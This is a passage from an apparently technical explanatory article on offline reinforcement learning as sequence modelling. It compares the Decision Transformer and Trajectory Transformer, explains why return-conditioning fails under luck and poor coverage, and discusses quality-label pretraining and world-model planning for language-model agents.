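Copying the top tenth of the robot logs worked as well as the Decision Transformer, but the same method did far worse on the two Atari games. Chen and colleagues link this to using only 1% of the Atari data, and suggest that the Decision Transformer did better because it could learn from all of the recorded games and still aim for a high score. They didn't consider percentile cloning practical, since finding the best percentage to copy requires trying several policies in the real environment. But choosing a target return for the Decision Transformer can require the same kind of trial and error.

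Emmons and colleagues found more evidence of imitation. They gave a two-layer network only the current state and a target return, and it averaged 71.7 on the nine robot logs, close to the Decision Transformer's 74.7. One of these logs mixes data from a mediocre policy and an expert, and there the network could reproduce either policy's level of performance but nothing in between. It scored about 70 with a target of 100 and about 105 with a target of 110.

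### A good policy without a transition model

Chen and colleagues describe the Decision Transformer as "fundamentally model-free". They train it only on the player's half of the loss decomposition, which covers the actions, and leave out the environment's half. Adding the states and returns to the loss didn't improve performance. The trained network has no output for the next state, so a planner can't use it to predict what an action would do.

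A policy that copies good games could earn the Decision Transformer's scores without any information about how the environment works, so those scores are not evidence that sequence models learn transitions. The model's activations may well contain such information anyway.

When Chen and colleagues let the Decision Transformer read only the current step, its Breakout score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 and its Pong score from 106.1 to 2.5. They suggest that earlier steps help the network identify which of the many policies in the training data it is imitating. If so, it is making the same kind of inference as Andreas's network, which inferred what kind of author had written an article.

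### The Trajectory Transformer step by step

Janner, Li and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, treat a robot's log much more like text than the Decision Transformer does. They divide the range of every number in the log into 100 bins, and each bin is a token. For a robot with 17 sensor readings and 6 joints, the Decision Transformer would use three tokens per time step, while the Trajectory Transformer uses 25: 17 for the state, 6 for the action, one for the reward and one for the return-to-go.

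The network learns to predict all of these tokens. Leaving out the return-to-go, its training maximizes

$$\sum_t \Big[ \log p_{\theta}(s_t \mid \tau_{<t}) + \log p_{\theta}(a_t \mid s_t, \tau_{<t}) + \log p_{\theta}(r_t \mid s_t, a_t, \tau_{<t}) \Big]$$

where $\tau_{<t}$ is everything before step $t$. The first term trains a transition model, the second a policy and the third a reward model.

Janner and colleagues plan with a modified beam search. Ordinary beam search, a standard method in machine translation, builds up several sentences at once and keeps the most probable ones after each word. On the lamp log, it would return the most common game, in which the player leaves. To get high scores instead of typical behaviour, the Trajectory Transformer keeps the sequences with the highest predicted reward:

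1. Starting from the current state, the network samples likely actions and predicts the next state, reward and return-to-go for each.
2. For every sequence, the program adds the predicted rewards so far to the predicted return-to-go at the end. It keeps the sequences with the highest totals, 256 of them by default.
3. It extends these sequences in the same way until they are 15 steps long.
4. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, observes the real result, and plans again.

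This is model-based planning with some protection against unfamiliar actions whose results the model overestimates. The Trajectory Transformer samples its candidates from its predictions of what the logged players would do, so they rarely include such actions. In the lamp game, it would hardly ever sample "take lamp" with the drawer closed if no logged player had typed it in that situation.

By default, the search uses only the most probable value for each part of the next state, so it considers one future per action even when the result depends on chance. The predicted return-to-go estimates what the logged players went on to earn, which may be much less than a good planner could earn from the same position, so Janner and colleagues use this estimate only to guide the search.

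The same network can also imitate an expert with a different search. After training on expert logs, it used ordinary beam search and averaged 104% and 109% of the expert's score on two robots. In another version, the researchers put the desired final state at the front of each sequence, so the network learned to produce routes to a given goal. It reached 94% of the goals in small mazes it hadn't seen before.

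### How accurate were the predictions?

Janner and colleagues trained the Trajectory Transformer on the movements of a simulated humanoid, then had it predict 100 steps ahead without correction. The predicted motion looked the same as real motion in the simulator. They couldn't keep a more conventional set of one-step models accurate for more than a few dozen steps.

A version that could look back only one step was about equally accurate, so long memory wasn't the main reason for the improvement. The researchers credit much of it to the architecture and to predicting each state one number at a time. Memory mattered more when they hid half of the sensor readings at random.

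These rollouts are impressive, but they test an easy case for planning. All the training data came from one policy, and the network predicted that policy's actions along with the states. The test therefore measures how well the network continues familiar behaviour, but not how well it predicts what follows when a planner chooses different actions.

The benchmark scores are more relevant to that question, since the planner has to find actions that beat the average of the log. These are the averages that Janner and colleagues list for the same nine D4RL tasks:

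| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 47.7 |
| MBOP, an earlier planner with a learned model | 47.8 |
| Trajectory Transformer, bins of equal width | 72.6 |
| Decision Transformer | 74.7 |
| CQL | 77.6 |
| Trajectory Transformer, bins with equal amounts of data | 78.9 |

The best version scored far higher than the earlier planner and about the same as CQL. The gap between the two kinds of bins comes almost entirely from one task, where some recorded speeds were so extreme that bins of equal width became too coarse for precise control. On the other eight tasks, the two versions averaged 76.6 and 76.9.

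In a harder test, a four-legged robot has to walk through a maze, with a reward only at the goal. Few or no recorded runs cover the whole route, so a method has to combine pieces of different runs. The Decision Transformer averaged 11.8. Janner and colleagues replaced the Trajectory Transformer's predicted return-to-go with value estimates from implicit Q-learning (IQL), another offline method. This combination averaged 84.0, compared with 63.2 for IQL alone. The transition model clearly helped, but it needed a value function that it had not learned from prediction alone.

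Planning was also slow. To choose one action with the default settings and 25 tokens per step, the search ends with sequences that contain 96,000 predicted tokens in total. Janner and colleagues report that choosing an action can take up to several seconds when the network reads a long history, which is too slow for most robots.

In a later thesis, *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control*, Janner (2023) concludes that inaccurate predictions had been a major bottleneck for planning, and that search became the limit once sequence models improved the predictions. Janner's next system used a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and gradually refines it into a whole plan. Sampling from that model and planning with it are nearly the same operation.

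### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still build on the Decision Transformer, but recent comparisons suggest that the original has less of an advantage over simpler methods than it first appeared to. In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) returned to the idea of copying the best trajectories. They moved all rewards in nine D4RL datasets to the final step, which is supposed to suit the Decision Transformer, and trained a small ordinary network to copy the top 10% of trajectories. The network's average score was 78.2, against 75.4 for the Decision Transformer and 40.8 for CQL. It had about half as many parameters as the Decision Transformer and trained in a third of the time.

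A three-point lead is small compared with the variation between runs. Still, one fixed cutoff of 10% worked on most of the logs, which weakens Chen and colleagues' objection to percentile cloning. Omori and colleagues argue that when the only reward comes at the end, a return-to-go does little more than mark which trajectories are good.

Caunhye and Jeewa (2025), in *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, varied how often rewards arrive for a simulated four-legged robot. Averaged over their four logs, the scores were:

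| Rewards | Decision Transformer | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every step | 97.2 | 105.4 | 110.6 |
| Success or failure only | 98.5 | 96.9 | 83.3 |

The Decision Transformer was the least affected by the change and the weakest method when rewards were frequent. Its largest win came on a mixture of mediocre and expert play, where it scored 120.6 with success-or-failure rewards but 90.2 with the full rewards. The less informative rewards probably helped because Caunhye and Jeewa defined success as being in the top quarter of the log, so a target of "success" identified the trajectories to copy.

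Newer variants improve on the original Decision Transformer. In *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combine the return with the state instead of giving it a separate place in the sequence, which shortens the input by a third. On one type of robot log, this raised the scores from 86.8 to 94.2, from 107.6 to 111.1, and from 108.1 to 109.5. In *Decision Titan*, Waide and Lieck (2026) add a memory that keeps learning during play, so the network can use information from 20 times further back than its context window. They also mention a 2024 variant that improved results by predicting something about the future before choosing an action to fit it. Chen and colleagues' finding that prediction doesn't help may therefore be specific to their set-up.

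*Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) builds on the Trajectory Transformer's approach, using beam search over trajectories from a diffusion model. On a running task, seven of its eight search settings beat the strongest competing method.

### Which one resembles a language model?

*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the Trajectory Transformer as a dynamics model of whole trajectories, unlike sequence models that are used only as policies. A base language model shares some features with both kinds.

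| | Decision Transformer | Trajectory Transformer | Base language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the loss covers | actions | states, actions, rewards and returns | every token |
| Where the score comes in | as a target that the user sets | as a prediction | wherever the text mentions one |
| How it produces the next action | directly | by comparing predicted futures | directly |

Pretraining resembles the Trajectory Transformer's training, because the loss includes the environment's replies as well as the player's commands. Ordinary prompting is more like how the Decision Transformer chooses actions, because the program samples the next words without checking their consequences, even if the network could predict them.

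So a language model's good actions in response to an ordinary prompt are weak evidence that it has a good transition model, as they are for the Decision Transformer. Using a language model the way the Trajectory Transformer is used requires comparing the predicted results of several actions, as Huang and colleagues did in the online shop with a fine-tuned world model.

Prompts can also set a target. Records of chess games often list the players' ratings and the result before the moves, so a prompt that begins with two high ratings and a win for White works rather like a target return. But most documents put the outcome at the end, so the network learns to predict it from the actions, which is closer to how the Trajectory Transformer uses rewards.

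The Trajectory Transformer shows that next-token training can produce a transition model good enough to plan with, at least for simulated robots. However, its training data recorded the state, action and reward at every step, which ordinary documents don't. Language-model pretraining resembles the Trajectory Transformer's training in that both predict every token, but developers can change this during fine-tuning. If they mask the environment's outputs from the loss, the model is trained only to predict actions, like the Decision Transformer.

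## When does asking for a good outcome yield a good action?

The Decision Transformer outputs the action that usually accompanied the requested return in its log. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022), Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues use Bayes' rule to write out the policy that a perfectly trained network of this kind follows:

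$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \pi_{\beta}(a \mid s)\; \frac{p_{\beta}(g \mid s, a)}{p_{\beta}(g \mid s)}$$

Here $\pi_{\beta}$ is the behaviour policy and $g$ is the requested return. The numerator is how often players who took action $a$ in state $s$ went on to earn $g$. The denominator is how often players in that state earned $g$, whichever action they took. The network therefore starts from the logged players' action probabilities and shifts probability towards actions that were followed by the requested return more often than average.

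In the long lamp log, one player in five opens the drawer, and half of those players score 8. Nobody who leaves at once scores 8. Opening the drawer is the best choice, and a request for 8 gives it a probability of $0.2 \times 0.5 / 0.1 = 1$.

But the formula doesn't include an action's average return. If an action sometimes earned the requested return, how badly it turned out the rest of the time doesn't matter.

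### A gamble and a sure point

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows what can go wrong with a one-move game. The player has three options, which the logged players chose equally often. The first always scores 1 point. The second is a gamble that scores 1 point half the time and loses 6 points otherwise, averaging −2.5. The third is a gamble that averages −5 and never scores exactly 1 point.

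Suppose we request a return of 1. The sure option produced this return in all of its games and the better gamble in half of them, so the policy gives the sure option a probability of 2/3 and the gamble 1/3. Its average score is

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) = -0.17$$

A player who always took the sure point would average 1. More data or a larger network wouldn't help, because the policy's conditional probabilities are already correct. Asking for a higher score can make the result worse. Only the worse gamble can yield its winning amount, so a policy asked for that amount chooses this gamble every time and loses 5 points on average.

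The probability of a trajectory is a product of the player's choices and the environment's responses, and conditioning on the return changes both. For the environment's half, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(s' \mid s, a, g) = T(s' \mid s, a)\; \frac{p(g \mid s, a, s')}{p(g \mid s, a)}$$

Among the logged games that ended with 1 point, every gamble won, so the gamble's apparent chance of winning is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 / \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$. An agent can copy the choices in those games but not the luck, because the real game draws its results from $T$. Paster and colleagues point out that no policy could produce this set of games in the real environment.

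Some of the players here were lucky, but none knew anything that the log left out. This error therefore differs from the delusion in the prize-or-frog example, where the expert did have such knowledge.

This problem didn't show up in the early tests of the Decision Transformer, which used Atari games and simulated robots. These are almost deterministic, so a sequence of actions that worked once will usually work again. Conversations and road traffic are much less predictable.

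### Separating choices from luck

Paster and colleagues prove a condition for when a request is safe. They assume unlimited data and a policy that sees the whole history. Under those assumptions, the policy reliably achieves a goal $z$ if and only if knowing that a trajectory achieved $z$ gives no extra information about how the environment responded:

$$p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) = p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, z)$$

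An earlier draft of the theorem required the condition to hold only given the latest state and action. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues found a counterexample, and the corrected theorem uses the full history. A return of 1 fails the condition because it reveals that the player won the gamble, while "the player chose the gamble" meets it because the result stays unknown.

Their method, ESPER, looks for goals that pass:

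1. A network sorts the recorded trajectories into groups. Its training favours groups that help predict the players' actions and penalizes groups that help a second network predict the environment's next state.
2. Another network estimates the average return of each group.
3. A Decision Transformer trains as usual, except that each trajectory carries its group's average return in place of its own.

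In the gambling game, the ideal groups contain one option each, with averages of 1, −2.5 and −5. The gamble that averages −2.5 now gets that label whether it wins or loses, and asking for 1 selects only the sure option.

Paster and colleagues also tested two longer games. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it sometimes fails to block the rightmost column. Half of the data comes from a player who drops every piece there and hopes for the best. In a shortened version of the puzzle 2048, new tiles appear at random and the player wins by building a 128 tile. These are the best average scores that each method reached, where 1 is the maximum:

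| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four score for the Decision Transformer is doubtful, because the paper elsewhere gives its maximum as 0.2, and a simpler return-conditioned network reached 0.24. The 2048 result is clearer. Training on all 5 million frames instead of 5% of the log did not improve the return-conditioned agent, but it brought ESPER's scores closer to the requested ones. On nine nearly deterministic robot logs, where luck hardly matters, the two methods averaged 62.7 and 64.2.

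Unlike the Decision Transformer, ESPER has to train a transition model, as model-based methods do. It uses this model to tell the effects of choices from those of luck. Paster and colleagues warn that ESPER's grouping of trajectories may fail where the model is poor.

Another fix is to replace returns with value estimates. *ACT* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2023) labels each action with its advantage, which is its value minus the average value of the position: $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. In the gambling game, the logged players average −2.17 points, so the sure option has an advantage of 3.17 and the gambles have −0.33 and −2.83. Asking for the highest advantage therefore selects the sure option. One of the paper's two estimators averages over later chance events, as in this example. The other relies partly on the rewards a player received, so its estimates still partly reflect luck.

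### How much luck is too much?

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a limit on how far the earned return can fall short of the requested one. Each of the $H$ steps in an episode gives a reward between 0 and 1, and the theorem has three conditions:

- **Near-determinism.** Every action in every state has a usual result, and the chance of any other reward or next state is at most $\epsilon$. The starting state can still be random.
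- **Return coverage.** From every starting state, at least a share $\alpha$ of the logged trajectories earned exactly the requested return.
- **A consistent target.** After each step, the target falls by the reward just received, as it does in the Decision Transformer.

With unlimited data and a perfectly trained policy, the average shortfall is then at most

$$\epsilon \left( \frac{1}{\alpha} + 2 \right) H^2$$

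The factor $H^2$ appears because something unusual can happen at any of $H$ steps and can lower the return by up to $H$ points. The factor $1/\alpha$ appears because the rarer the requested return is, the larger the share of successful games that can be due to luck. If one game in 100 earns the requested return, and one in 1,000 earns it by luck, then a tenth of the successes are lucky.

For an episode of 10 steps with $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points out of a possible 10. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the bound is 10.2, which guarantees nothing. Requests for exceptional results are therefore the riskiest, even when the environment almost always behaves predictably.

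In one of their examples, a player chooses between a guaranteed 0.99 points and a 1% chance of 1 point. Only the gamble can yield 1 point, so a policy asked for 1 point always gambles and averages 0.01. When asked for 0.99, it takes the guaranteed points.

In another example, no requested return reliably produces the good action. The good action yields 1 point 99% of the time, but the logged players chose it in only 1% of games. In the rest, they chose a bad action that yields 1 point 1% of the time. Both actions therefore produce equally many wins in the log, and a policy asked for a return of 1 picks each with probability one half. It averages 0.5 points, while always choosing the good action would average 0.99. Requesting 0, the only other return in the log, almost always produces the bad action.

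If the environment is fully deterministic, $\epsilon$ and the shortfall are both zero. The policy then earns exactly the return the user requests, provided that some logged players earned it from the same starting state. The user still has to know the best achievable return.

### Scores that almost nobody earns

Poor coverage can be a serious obstacle even when outcomes don't depend on luck. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic game in which the first move leads to one of two branches, which we can think of as a north room and a south room. In the north room, each correct move earns 1 point, but the logged players make it only 10% of the time. In the south room, each correct move earns half a point, and they make it 50% of the time. One wrong move in either room ends the scoring.

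A careful player should go north, where a perfect run earns about twice as much. But scoring 3 points takes three correct moves in a row in the north room, which has a probability of $0.1^3 = 0.001$, and six in the south room, which has a probability of $0.5^6 \approx 0.016$. Most players who scored 3 therefore went south, and a policy asked for 3 points will usually go south too.

Only totals above $H/2$ indicate that the player went north, because nobody can earn that much in the south room. Fewer than one logged game in $10^{H/2}$ has such a total. With 20 steps, we would need a log of at least about 10 billion games to see one.

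Dynamic programming, the approach behind Q-learning and CQL, needs far less data here because it works out the value of each state from the values of the states that follow it. A few hundred games would be enough to learn which move earns a point in the north room and that this move leads to another chance to score. Dynamic programming can combine this information into a perfect run even if no player completed one, whereas outcome conditioning needs a complete successful game in the data.

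In practice, dynamic programming with neural networks can be unstable, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that outcome conditioning sometimes did better. The Decision Transformer beat both value-based methods on a log of only 25 demonstrations, in which people controlled a simulated hand holding a pen. The value-based methods did much better in mazes, where the recorded paths were poor but covered the mazes well.

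### Joining parts of different games

Another of their examples has two groups of players and a shared junction. Players in the first group start at A and earn nothing. Half of them go to the junction and always turn left, and the rest go elsewhere. Players in the second group start at C, go to the junction, and always turn right, which earns 1 point.

The best plan from A is to go to the junction and turn right, but nobody who started at A did so. Dynamic programming finds this plan easily because a right turn at the junction is worth 1 point, so moving from A to the junction is also worth 1.

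No logged game from A has a return of 1, so outcome conditioning has nothing to copy if we request that return. If we request 0 instead, the policy goes to the junction half the time. It has earned no reward by then, so its target is still 0 and it turns left.

A policy that reads only its current position would turn right if someone raised its target to 1 at the junction. The Decision Transformer also reads the earlier steps, and no player who came from A ever turned right. In simulated mazes of this type, a network that used only the current position did almost as well as dynamic programming on an easy version, while the Decision Transformer failed completely. Adding recorded paths that led away from the junction made the simpler network fail too. It seems to have succeeded earlier by following the most common path until it reached positions where the data showed the way to the goal.

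The route-finding version of the Decision Transformer avoided this problem by choosing a new target at each node. In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025), Liu, Yang and colleagues generalize this idea. At every step, their method estimates the highest return-to-go that any logged trajectory earned from the current state and uses it as the new target. At the junction, the target becomes 1 and the policy turns right.

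The policy still reaches the junction only half the time, because every recorded return from A is 0. The fix is to relabel the log as well, working backwards from the last step. The move from A to the junction gets a new return of 1, because a logged trajectory earned 1 from the junction. Asking for a return of 1 at A now produces the correct move.

They prove that, in a deterministic environment, $H-1$ passes of relabelling are enough to find the best policy among those that use only logged actions. After that many passes, the method strongly resembles dynamic programming, although each pass uses only returns from the log or from earlier relabellings.

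Changing the targets alone produced small practical gains. The table compares average scores on the nine D4RL robot logs with scores on one medium-sized maze for a four-legged robot.

| Method | Nine robot logs | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 74.7 | 0 |
| With the new targets | 76.4 | 3.4 |
| With the new targets and learned values | 85.0 | 48.4 |
| QT, an earlier transformer with learned values | 89.8 | 59.3 |

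In theory, joining trajectories does not require a conventional value function, but the maze scores show how much one still helps when a task depends heavily on joining them.

The new targets also don't correct for luck. In the choice between a certain return of 0.99 and a 1% chance of 1, the highest return in the log is 1, so the method would request 1 and take the 1% chance. Liu and colleagues prove that their method converges in random environments, but it can converge to a very bad policy. They call this a fundamental limitation and leave it as an open problem.

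### Three cards

A policy can also choose badly because it expects bad play later. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. If the first card is a heart, the player wins with probability one half, whatever cards follow. Any other sequence loses.

The best strategy is obviously three diamonds. But suppose the logged players chose every card at random. After a first diamond, they completed the set only a quarter of the time, while a first heart won half the time. Conditioning on a win gives the first diamond a probability of

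$$p(\text{diamond} \mid \text{win}) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{4}}{\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2}} = \frac{1}{3}$$

So the policy picks the worse first card two times in three.

But after a first diamond, this policy would play perfectly. Only another diamond can lead to a win, so conditioning on a win gives that move a probability of 1. The policy avoids the first diamond because the random players would have wasted it, even though the policy itself would not. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence, where the network predicts how the players in its data behave, but the agent built from those predictions plays differently.

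The general cause lies in the term $p_{\beta}(\text{win} \mid s, a)$ in the Bayes formula. With a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, this term is the value of taking action $a$ and then playing like the logged players. Conditioning on a win therefore improves the current action without accounting for any improvement in later ones.

This example still depends on chance. If a first heart led to a win through particular later cards instead of a coin flip, the conditioned policy would always pick those cards and win every game with either first card. This agrees with the deterministic case of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' theorem. Here, a mistaken view of future play causes harm by leading the agent to take an unnecessary gamble.

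### Retraining on the agent's own games

Douglas and colleagues prove that repetition removes the incoherence. The agent plays many games, keeps the ones it won, and trains on those. Each round conditions the latest policy on winning:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) = p_{\pi_k}(a \mid s, \text{win})$$

In the card game, each retraining round after the initial conditioning doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, because the policy now wins every game that starts with a diamond and only half of the others.

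| Policy | First card is a diamond | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Conditioned on winning | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one round of retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two rounds | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three rounds | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Conditioning helps from the start, even though it makes the first card worse, because it repairs the two later choices.

The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states and actions, a fixed number of steps, and a single win-or-lose reward at the end. The starting policy must give every action nonzero probability. Under these conditions, the sequence of policies converges to an optimal one. Incoherence, measured as how much conditioning on a win changes the policy, summed over all states, falls to zero in the limit.

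The same process can correct for luck. In the earlier example where every request failed, the first conditioned policy chose the good and bad actions equally often. When that policy plays its own games, the good action leads to 99 wins for every win from the bad one, so the next policy chooses the good action 99% of the time. But the agent has to collect these games in the real environment, because retraining on the original log wouldn't change the policy.

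The guarantee doesn't extend to every method that learns from its own successes. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues reported in 2022 that upside-down reinforcement learning can diverge in stochastic environments. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, 2025) derives explicit estimates of how the stability of such methods, including online versions of the Decision Transformer, depends on the transition probabilities.

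Douglas and colleagues tested retraining in tic-tac-toe against an opponent that moves at random. They first trained a small transformer on all 255,168 possible games. Then they twice conditioned it on winning, recorded 10,000 of its games, and trained it further on those games. They counted a win as 1 and a draw as one half.

| Conditioned on winning | Score when playing first | Score when playing second |
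|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After one round | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| After two rounds | 0.83 | 0.68 |

The network always played first in the retraining games, so some of what it learned carried over to playing second. When it went first without being asked to win, its play also improved, from 0.57 to 0.77.

The higher scores fit the theory, but they don't establish that incoherence was the cause. In games where the network moved first, the researchers' measure of the gap between conditioned and unconditioned play fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. They note that the theory predicts a decline only in the limit. Further training on games like the network's own could have improved its play for other reasons.

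### Asking a language model for expert work

A prompt such as "The following proof is by a leading mathematician" also conditions on something good. For a base model, the Bayes formula applies directly with this description in place of the return. The model should favour continuations that are more common after such descriptions than in general, to the extent that it has learned the real frequencies.

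Describing an author carries different risks from describing a result. "By a leading mathematician" is true of the author whether or not a particular proof succeeds, so it resembles one of ESPER's groups, whereas "This investment returned ten times the money" depends partly on luck.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 investors buy a broad fund and 100 put everything into one small company. If two of those 100 multiply their money by ten and nobody else does, every true story of a tenfold return is about a bet on the small company, which failed 98% of the time. A model that continues these stories accurately will recommend that bet. This follows from the formula. The gambling experiments used small networks trained on game logs, so they don't measure how often language models make this mistake.

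Predictor-policy incoherence might also have a counterpart in language models. If most programmers who start an ambitious design fail to get it working, a base model asked for working code might avoid such designs even when it could finish them. Douglas and colleagues suggest that incoherence may help explain why language models need careful prompts. Their evidence comes from tic-tac-toe, so this remains a conjecture for language models.

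Researchers have tested expert prompts mostly on finished assistants, with mixed results. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that an expert role usually improved performance or made no significant difference, but that irrelevant details about the expert could lower performance by almost 30 percentage points. In the Bayes formula, details unrelated to the quality of the work should have no effect, so these models weren't simply selecting competent authors.

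*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) tested six models. Expert roles lowered accuracy in all four subject areas of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, they helped in five of eight categories, including science and information extraction, but hurt in coding, mathematics and the humanities. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared four kinds of prompt on 1,140 questions with 38 expert roles. The overall differences were small, and the roles mainly changed the style of the answers.

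These results are a poor test of the formula. Developers have already trained assistants to give good answers to ordinary questions, so an expert role has much less room to improve their answers than it might with a base model. A better test would be to train base models on text by authors of known skill, label some of it by skill, and check whether the label changes the quality of the continuation by the predicted amount.

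### Training with quality labels

Developers can also label the training data themselves, as we did when we wrote the final score at the top of each lamp transcript. CTRL, a language model from 2019, was trained on documents that began with codes indicating, for example, where the text came from. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used labels for quality, which *Steerable by Design* (2026) describes as two special tokens, one for good text and one for bad. According to *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), prompting the trained model with the high-quality label made it produce text that people preferred.

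This is much closer to the Decision Transformer than an expert prompt is, because the training data includes the outcome explicitly. It is also a favourable case for outcome conditioning. If a program scores the text alone, the text determines the score. Adding a token is also deterministic, so $\epsilon$ is zero in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' theorem. A model that had learned the conditional probabilities perfectly would always produce text with the requested score, if the data contained such text.

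Luck matters again when the label depends on events outside the text. A bad medical recommendation may be labelled "good" because the patient happened to recover. Human ratings also involve some luck, because a tired or generous rater may approve a poor answer.

A label is also more stable if the text can't override it. *Steerable by Design* illustrates this with a model trained on Wikipedia and Reddit. The model has to infer the source from the text so far, so a few sentences that sound like Reddit can push it into what the paper calls a "Reddit mode". An expert prompt has the same weakness, because a careless sentence makes an expert author less likely, just as the bouncing glass made realistic prose less likely.

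If a separate input specifies the source, the model doesn't have to infer it, and the careless sentence can't change it. *Steerable by Design* builds such an input from a large vocabulary of features, which a sparse autoencoder extracts from a network's activations.

*Introspective X Training* (2026) uses either five quality labels or written critiques, and reports that this feedback improves scaling at every stage of training. At inference, the prompt includes a label or critique that describes high-quality output. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) uses artificial grammars to study models trained with labels but prompted without them. The benefit of the labels depended on how much the prompt revealed about the hidden properties of the text.

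Labels don't remove the limits on coverage and on combining examples. With five grades, requesting the top one selects for the best work in the data, but no grade requests anything better. Because the state is the whole text so far, two long documents rarely share an exact state where a model could switch from one author's good opening to another author's good ending. Combining them therefore depends on how well the network generalizes, and the theorems about returns don't show how well large language models do this.

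## Do predicting and acting help each other?

There are three main ways to turn a language model's predictions into better actions:

- Before each real step, an agent can simulate several actions and choose the one with the best predicted result. The purchase check in the online shop was a small example.
- An agent can practise inside the simulation, using reinforcement learning, and later act in the real environment without a simulator.
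- A single network can first learn to predict how an environment responds and then learn to act in it.

### Searching before acting

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, used a single language model as both agent and simulator. They call the method RAP, and ran it on LLaMA-33B, a base model with 33 billion parameters. In a puzzle about stacking blocks, the state is a written description of the arrangement and an action is a move such as picking up the orange block. The model predicts what each move changes, and a program searches through the possible sequences:

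1. It follows promising moves through the part of the tree it has already explored.
2. At the end of that branch, it adds several new moves, and the model predicts the arrangement after each.
3. It continues from there until it reaches the goal or a depth limit.
4. It uses the rewards along the path to update the estimated value $Q$ of every move on it.

In the first step, the program picks the move with the highest value of

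$$Q(s,a) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $N(s)$ counts visits to the arrangement, $N(s,a)$ counts how often the program has tried the move from there, and $w$ controls how much it explores. Suppose $w$ is 1 and the program has visited an arrangement ten times. A move with a value of 0.6 after eight tries scores 1.14, while a move with a value of 0.4 after two tries scores 1.47. The program picks the second move because it knows less about it.

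On puzzles that take two, four or six moves, RAP succeeded 64% of the time on average. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning in one pass, almost always failed. In one setting, LLaMA-33B with RAP also beat GPT-4 with chain of thought by 33% in relative terms.

These results are good evidence that a base model can predict simple transitions well enough to plan with. But the program listed the legal moves and rewarded arrangements that met more of the goal's conditions, so the model only had to predict what a legal move would change. Part of the gain may come from this help and from the search itself.

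*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to websites, where an agent often can't undo a step such as placing an order. Its system, WebDreamer, proposes several actions and has a model describe in a sentence or two how the page would change after each. GPT-4o then rates each prediction as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). WebDreamer averages the ratings over several simulations, carries out the best action, and starts again from the real page.

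The table gives success rates in percent. "Real tree search" tries actions on the site itself and backtracks, which requires a copy of the site that researchers can reset.

| Method | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulation | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| Real tree search | 26.2 | – | – |
| WebDreamer with GPT-4o | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| WebDreamer with Qwen2-VL-7B | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
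| WebDreamer with Dreamer-7B | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |

Simulation with WebDreamer gave most of the benefit of real tree search in far less time. On a classified-ads site, a task took 68 seconds without simulation, 184 with it and 749 with tree search. The samples are small, though. The gain with GPT-4o on Mind2Web-Live was five tasks out of 104.

The last two rows compare world models under the same search procedure. Dreamer-7B is Qwen2-VL-7B fine-tuned on 3.1 million interactions, which a program collected by clicking and typing largely at random on web pages. The model helped on only one of the three benchmarks before fine-tuning, which then raised success rates by 4 to 5 points on all three, so the quality of the predictions matters.

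Gu and colleagues found that simulating only one step ahead worked best. This keeps errors from building up, but the agent also can't find a plan whose benefits appear several steps later unless the scoring model's scores already reflect them.

### A simulator for seven kinds of environment

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (June 2026) trains a general simulator on a much larger scale, with more than 10 million recorded interactions from seven domains: calls to software tools, web search, terminals, software engineering, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. All observations are text, and the model receives screens as structured lists of their elements. The simulator has two versions, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, and training has three stages.

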